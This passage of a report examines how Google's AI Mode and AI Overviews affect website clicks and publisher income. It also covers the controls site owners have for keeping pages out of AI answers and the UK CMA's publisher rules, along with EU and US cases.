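The average mostly reflects one very large site, which had 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks. The click-through rate for the other sites works out at about 0.7%. Schwartz's site also had a rate of 0.7% from AI features, higher than its 0.4% for Google Search overall.

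Google says that 50% of the sites that appear in its AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. A separate check of ten sites in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) found that the combined click-through rate from AI features was less than half the rate from web search.

Both findings can be true. Imagine just two websites:

| Website | AI impressions | AI clicks | AI click-through rate | Rate in Search overall |
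|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 2% |
| Large | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Together | 1,010,000 | 2,300 | 0.23% | Between 1% and 2% |

Half of these sites do better in AI features, as Google says. But the combined AI rate is far below the rate for Search overall, because the large site has nearly all the impressions. Google's figure reflects how many websites do better, while Southern's is closer to what happens to the average link.

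Wilson-Beales checked a different group of sites and found that most had a lower click-through rate in AI features. Between the two periods he compared, AI impressions rose on every site, while the click-through rate fell on most of them. Recent articles did better than old ones on the two sites where he checked, but they also did so in ordinary search.

Google also says its AI features send "billions of clicks to the web every week". In August 2025, it said that Google as a whole sent billions of clicks every day. These figures are too vague to work out AI's share of the total. If "billions" means anything from two to nine billion, the share could be anywhere from 3% to 64%.

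None of these figures show how many visits a site would have had without AI. One website tried to find out by temporarily withdrawing from Google's AI features. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports that clicks on the site's regular listings may have risen as a result. If they did, the site lost less than the estimated 21% of its clicks by withdrawing.

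### What AI Overviews have done to clicks

There is more research on AI Overviews than on AI Mode. The most widely quoted figure is a 58% drop in clicks on the top search result, from Ahrefs, a company that sells marketing software. Ahrefs' *New Research* (2026) compared how often people clicked on that result for 300,000 search terms in December 2023, before AI Overviews, and in December 2025.

Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* shows the calculation:

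1. For search terms that later got an AI Overview, the click-through rate fell from 7.3% to 1.6%.
2. For informational search terms without an AI Overview, the rate also fell, from 7.6% to 3.9%. This is a drop of almost half.
3. Ahrefs assumed that the first group would have fallen by the same proportion if AI Overviews didn't exist. That gives an expected rate of 3.7%.
4. The actual rate of 1.6% is 58% below the expected 3.7%.

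The third step is the weakest because Google chooses which searches get an AI Overview, and it may choose questions that are easy to answer without a click. Clicks from those searches might have fallen faster even without the overviews. The 58% figure is therefore a correlation, and it applies only to the top result on pages with an AI Overview, not to all the visits that websites get from Google.

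Data from Germany show a similar drop. According to PPC Land, the search data company SISTRIX found that AI Overviews reduced the click-through rate of the top result from 27% to 11%, a fall of 59%.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives a better estimate of cause and effect. They used a browser extension to record the browsing of more than 1,000 Americans for two weeks, and some participants got Google results without AI Overviews. Clicks on ordinary results fell by about 39.8% where AI Overviews appeared. The effect was strongest when the overview was at the top of the page, where it drew attention away from the highest-ranked results. This could explain part of the gap between 39.8% and the Ahrefs figure, which covers only the top result.

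Click-through rates have also changed since Ahrefs collected its data. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews CTR shows early signs of recovery* cites figures from the marketing agency Seer Interactive showing that click-through on searches with AI Overviews rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026. Pages cited in an overview had a rate of about 2.1%, compared with 0.9% for uncited pages on the same results page. Searches without an overview had a rate of about 3.3%.

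These percentages do not apply to AI Mode, which usually has no list of ordinary links below the answer. AI Mode also accounted for very little of Google's traffic when the side-by-side view launched. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* describes a study by the research company SparkToro, in which 0.34% of searches moved into AI Mode between January and April 2026. That figure may miss people who open AI Mode directly, and the study left out Google's mobile search app. Google has added more ways into AI Mode since then, so the share is probably higher now.

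### Are the remaining visits worth more?

Google's main reply to publishers is that the clicks they still get are better. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (August 2025) that the total number of clicks had been "relatively stable" over the year and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks". By this she meant clicks after which people don't quickly go back to Google. Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* points out that she didn't explain what "relatively stable" means.

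Reid has also argued that AI Overviews mostly replace shallow visits. If she is right, the remaining visits should be longer on average. But Agarwal and Sen found that people who clicked after seeing an AI Overview spent about as long on websites as people who searched without one, and were about as likely to leave after a single page. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) describes an update to what is probably the same experiment. The update also found no measurable difference in how often people returned to search, a measure very close to Google's own definition of quality.

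The side-by-side view makes that definition less useful, because someone who opens a disappointing page can go straight to the next link in the chat without going back. If Google judged clicks only by quick returns, it would count the visit to the disappointing page as a quality click.

Google may have adjusted its measurements, but it hasn't explained how. Gabe thinks Navboost, a Google system that can affect rankings, can't work the way it used to when the chat stays open as people move from page to page. Navboost uses 13 months of data on how people interact with search results. If he is right, data from AI Mode on how people use a website could raise or lower its ranking in ordinary search.

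Publishers' income is harder to connect to AI Mode. Index Exchange, a marketplace where websites sell advertising space, found that 69% of its publishers had fewer chances to sell ads in 2025 than in 2024. The average decline was 14%, according to PPC Land. Fewer ad opportunities don't always mean less money, since prices can rise. A site may also have fewer opportunities because it removed ads from its pages or lost visitors from social media. The data end before the side-by-side view existed, so they don't measure its effect on publishers.

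### The comparison with Google Sidewiki

Gert Mellak, a search consultant, described the new layout as "Google Sidewiki coming to the age of AI." Google launched Sidewiki in 2009 as a feature of its browser toolbar that let people comment on any web page in a sidebar. Google discontinued it in 2011. PPC Land says this was partly because publishers objected to a permanent Google panel beside their content.

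The complaint is similar today. With both Sidewiki and AI Mode, Google uses part of the window for its own content, and the website has no say in what appears there. A retailer can't stop AI Mode from telling a shopper that its coffee maker is hard to clean, just as it couldn't remove a bad review from Sidewiki.

But Sidewiki's comments were public, so the retailer could at least read them and reply, whereas an AI Mode conversation is private and the next shopper may get a different answer. The retailer also has more reason to tolerate AI Mode, because the chat may have brought the shopper to its page.

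## Can a website keep its pages out, and what do regulators require?

A website can keep its pages out of the answers AI Mode writes from web searches, and since 3 December 2026 UK rules have required Google to offer that choice. But the controls are designed for pages that Google's crawler collects. They don't clearly stop a reader who has a page open in Chrome from sharing it with AI Mode.

A page's text could reach AI Mode in three ways:

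1. Google takes it from its search index, the stored copies of pages its crawler, Googlebot, has visited.
2. Google's servers request the page when someone asks about it.
3. Chrome sends a copy of a tab the reader has shared.

### Pages from Google's search index

Pages normally reach AI Mode through Google's search index. According to Google's current guide for site owners, its ordinary ranking systems retrieve pages from the index and the model bases its answer on them, which is called grounding. A page qualifies only if it is in the index, can appear in search results with a snippet (the lines of text under a link), and belongs to a site that hasn't opted out of AI features.

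Site owners have several controls, most of them listed in Google's *AI features and your website*, an older guide:

| Control | Effect on answers from the index | Effect on ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| noindex tag | Keeps the page out | Removes the page |
| nosnippet tag | Keeps the page out | Removes the text under the link |
| data-nosnippet, max-snippet | Limit which text, or how much of it, Google can show | Same limits |
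| robots.txt rule for Googlebot | Stops Google from reading the page | Same, though the bare link may still appear |
| Google-Extended | None | None |
| Search generative AI control (2026) | Keeps the site out | None intended |

Some of these controls work against each other. Googlebot has to read a page to find its tags, so if an owner adds nosnippet and also blocks the page in robots.txt, Googlebot won't see the tag. A PDF can't hold a tag, but a website can send the same instruction with the file, using X-Robots-Tag. According to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates Control What You Share With Google Search Doc*, Google added this option and others to a help document in October.

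Google-Extended is a robots.txt setting that lets a website refuse the use of its pages for training Gemini models and for grounding in the Gemini app and Google's developer services. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Google-Extended* that it doesn't block AI Mode or AI Overviews. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, it does cover training of the models that write those features' answers. AI Mode can therefore still quote new articles from a newspaper that has refused training through Google-Extended.

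#### The control Google added in 2026

The option in the last row of the table is the only one that separates AI answers from ordinary search. Google announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that it began testing the option on 3 June 2026. Owners find it in Search Console, and it covers AI Mode, AI Overviews and the AI features in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* that Google started rolling it out worldwide at the end of August. A change to the setting usually takes effect within days, whereas a new tag works only after Googlebot revisits the page, which can take months.

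The retailer in Google's coffee-maker example might want AI Mode to link to its product pages but not use its cleaning guides. The control applies to "properties", the sites or parts of sites an owner has registered in Search Console. The retailer could register the folder with the guides as a separate property and exclude only that. It would have to register the exact address the guides use, because a property that starts with "https://www." doesn't cover the same folder without the "www".

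Opting out removes the retailer's pages from AI Mode's answers, but Google warns that similar content from other sites may still appear. If four other shops publish the same specifications, AI Mode can describe the machine just as well and link to them instead. The control also doesn't override Merchant Center, which shops use to send product listings to Google, so the retailer's price might still appear.

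News sites that opt out could also lose their place in the Top Stories boxes that appear inside AI Overviews. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* reports that John Shehata, who runs the news-search tracking company NewzDash, expects this, though Google hasn't confirmed it. The article also cites NewzDash figures showing that 15.5% of US trending-news results with a Top Stories box had it inside an AI Overview.

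### Pages fetched to answer a question

A user can also paste a page's address into AI Mode and ask about it. Google's guide describes retrieval from the index but doesn't explain whether AI Mode requests a fresh copy in this case. This would matter for a site that blocks Googlebot, or for a price that changed an hour ago.

Google has generally treated requests made for a user differently from crawling, and tools that make such requests have often ignored robots.txt. If AI Mode worked this way, a robots.txt rule might not keep Google out, though a login page still would. The Search Console control might not apply either, because Google describes its effect on content "crawled from your site".

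A site owner could test whether AI Mode fetches pages live by publishing a page that nothing links to, pasting its address into AI Mode on a device where the page isn't open, and checking the server's log. A request from Google would show that AI Mode can trigger a live fetch. If no request arrived and AI Mode couldn't describe the page, it probably relied on the index.

### Tabs shared by the reader

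Googlebot isn't involved when a reader shares a tab, so robots.txt and Google-Extended have no effect. The snippet tags control what Google Search shows from a page, and Google's older guide doesn't mention any effect on Chrome.

The 2026 control is harder to interpret. Google says the "exclude" option stops a site's content from "helping with grounding AI responses" in its AI search features. AI Mode is one of those features, so the option could also apply to an excluded site's page in an open tab. But Google's explanation of what happens after a site opts out refers only to crawled content, and the rest of Google's page covers links, impressions and crawling without mentioning tabs. It therefore seems more likely that the option applies only to crawled content.

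Opting out indirectly affects the side-by-side view, because AI Mode won't link to the excluded site and people can't open its pages from an answer. They can still reach those pages by following a link on another website while the chat is open, or add a page from the plus menu.

A **paywall** can keep non-subscribers from sharing an article, because Chrome can't copy text that the website never sent. It probably doesn't limit what subscribers share. Once they open the article, the text is on the page, and Dan Petrovic's tests showed Google's assistant reading pages behind a login. Some news sites send everyone the full article and cover most of it with a subscription notice, and Chrome's page description may include the covered text.

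Chrome won't share some tabs, but it isn't clear whether a website can deliberately cause this. The "Never share these sites" list that Google tested in June is for users, not website owners.

Chrome leaves frames from a second domain out of its page description, so a publisher could put its articles in such frames. But the screenshot would still include part of the article, and the change could make the articles harder to find in ordinary search, so few publishers are likely to think it's worth it.

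A proposed internet standard might eventually offer a cleaner solution. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025) describes a way for a website to send its preferences about AI along with each page. Chrome would receive them every time it loaded the page, whereas robots.txt is a separate file for crawlers. But the draft is about use by "automated systems", so someone would have to decide whether a reader's question to AI Mode counts as such use.

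Google has also promised to support a simpler signal in 2027, but it wouldn't keep a site's pages out of AI Mode. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, reports that one line in robots.txt will let a site refuse training by several AI companies. Google plans to treat that line like a Google-Extended block.

### Reader's tool or Google's use of the page?

A reader normally doesn't need a website's permission to copy a paragraph, translate it, or have a screen reader speak it aloud. Asking AI Mode "How easy is this to clean?" about a product page seems similar, and the retailer has already had the visit and the chance to sell something. If websites could block such questions, a retailer with something to hide could stop shoppers from checking its claims.

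Publishers can reply that AI Mode is more than a tool on the reader's computer. Chrome sends the page to Google, which writes its own text next to the article, adds material from other websites, and may link to a competitor. Google's promise not to train on raw page data doesn't cover saved answers, which may repeat passages from a subscriber-only article. Google could train on some of that text even if the publisher has blocked Google-Extended, unless Google filters it out.

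The main published positions are about crawled pages, so applying them to open tabs takes some guesswork. Many come from a consultation by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), summarized in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Corint Media, which represents press publishers, and the campaign group Movement for an Open Web argued that publishers had allowed crawling only so that Google could show and link to their work in search results. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, wanted Google to ask for explicit consent before using content in AI.

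Guardian Media Group argued that publicly available information isn't free for anyone to use for any purpose. This is the point that applies most directly to tabs, because it implies that letting someone read an article doesn't give Google permission to process it. But the company was writing about collections of web data, not about a reader asking for help with a page.

Google told the CMA that Search is an integrated product, not a set of separate features. In *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* (January 2026), Google wrote that new controls must not make Search "fragmented or confusing". *Google Defends AI Training As Fair Use In Governance Paper* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google also argues training on the public web should remain fair use, the US legal principle that allows some copying without permission. For tabs, Google could add that the reader chose to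 share the page.

That choice is a good argument when someone picks a tab and AI Mode answers from it alone. It is weaker when most of the answer comes from other websites, and would be weaker still with the automatic sharing Google tested in June 2026, because Chrome would then choose the pages.

### What the UK requires

The CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search on 10 October 2025, which allows the regulator to set rules for Google's conduct. The CMA imposed the publisher rule on 3 June 2026 in its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. Most of the rule took effect on 3 December 2026, and it runs until October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

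Google now has to:

- let publishers keep their content out of both the training and the grounding of its AI services
- allow them to do this for part of a site, and from 3 March 2027 for a single page
- give them figures on how people engage with their content in AI search features
- take reasonable steps to credit sources accurately and give people a clear way to reach them
- avoid punishing sites that opt out, for example by ranking them lower in ordinary search.

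The rule defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so it protects the coffee-maker retailer as well as newspapers. It applies to AI output shown to people in the UK, wherever the website is based. A German shop is therefore covered when someone in the UK asks about its machine, but not when someone in Germany does. Google has nevertheless chosen to offer its own control worldwide.

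Google once strongly resisted giving publishers separate choices for training and grounding in AI search. Press Gazette's *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping* describes internal slides from April 2024, on what choices to offer publishers, where this separation was labelled a "hard red line". Google now offers roughly that separation, with Google-Extended for training and the Search Console control for grounding.

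#### Click figures and single pages

The duty to report clicks also started on 3 December, as Dobler (2026) noted a few days beforehand in *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*. A month earlier, Google had nothing to announce, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*. Google added clicks to Search Console on 1 December.

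Publishers had asked for separate figures for AI Mode and AI Overviews. Google replied that the two were "increasingly functioning as a unified experience", and the CMA didn't see a convincing case for more detailed data, so Google's combined report can satisfy that part of the rule. But the CMA also expects Google, in its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, to give publishers an easy way to identify AI clicks and judge their quality. A total in Search Console doesn't show a retailer which visitors came from AI Mode or whether they bought anything.

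Google also objected to controls for single pages, warning that they would require constant recrawling and confuse users. The CMA saw no evidence that they would need more crawling and pointed out that Google already offers similar controls elsewhere. It still gave Google three extra months to build the single-page controls.

Another part of the rule requires Google to explain how it credits sources and measures accuracy. Google may already be trying to meet this requirement with *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which covers both subjects and what site owners can do when an answer credits the wrong page.

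#### Will publishers use the choice?

According to Steptoe's *The tiger awakes*, the News Media Association called the requirements a significant step towards a fairer digital economy, and the Publishers Association welcomed the ban on punishing sites that opt out. The British Copyright Council seems less enthusiastic, judging by the title of its *Tender steps in the right direction*.

Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies, who study competition law and policy, argue that an opt-out from AI Overviews would be ineffective because it wouldn't protect publishers' business models or give them a meaningful choice. They may be right. For example, if a retailer opts out alone, its competitors get the links. Opting out would put pressure on Google only if many shops did it together, but each would gain by staying in. Publishers with unique content have more bargaining power, because AI Mode can't replace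 an exclusive investigation as easily as a list of specifications.

The CMA accepts that it may need to do more and has said it will bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value" if necessary. This work could include payment terms, which some publishers asked for.

### Does the UK rule cover a shared tab?

The CMA's rule probably doesn't let a website keep an article out of AI Mode when a reader shares it from an open tab. The rule protects "Search Content", defined as material collected through Googlebot or another Google crawler that does the same job for general search, but Chrome collects the text of a shared tab. Neither the notice nor the CMA's notes on interpreting it mention shared tabs or the side-by-side view.

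Google must not get around an opt-out by acquiring the same content "through other sources", and a publisher could still argue that a reader's browser is one of those sources. But the CMA's example is Google knowingly paying another company to crawl a site that has opted out. A reader sharing one page to ask a question is quite different, because Google isn't seeking out the page. Automatic tab sharing would strengthen the publisher's case.

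The other argument is that the CMA expects Google to extend its controls to new AI features. This argument probably fails for the same reason, because the expectation applies only to features that use Search Content. The CMA can update its notes as technology changes, but it would probably need to change the definition of Search Content to cover tabs clearly.

### Cases in the EU and the United States

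The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode. The Commission's concerns included whether publishers are paid fairly and whether they can refuse this use without losing their place in Google Search. In the United States, Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025.

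Both cases began before Google released the side-by-side view, so neither was originally about it, but they could still affect it indirectly. For instance, if Google had to pay for the articles it uses in AI Mode's answers, publishers would have a reason to also ask for payment when an article comes from an open tab.

#### Promoting AI Mode through Chrome

Google's control of Chrome raises a separate competition question, because the browser puts AI Mode in front of people who might otherwise use a competitor. In the US government's search monopoly case, Judge Amit Mehta declined in September 2025 to order Google to sell Chrome and instead restricted exclusive deals for distributing Google's search and AI products. Those restrictions cover Google's contracts with other companies, so they don't prevent Google from putting an AI Mode button in its own browser.

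In September 2026 the UK's CMA consulted on a more direct measure, a rule about users' choice of search service (CMA, *Google's general search services*, 2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* that Chrome users on desktop computers and iOS would see a screen they couldn't skip, with up to 12 options that could include AI assistants. People could try their choice for at least a week. The CMA published the responses on 26 October and was still analyzing them. The screen might mean fewer people start in AI Mode, but it wouldn't give websites control over what their readers share.
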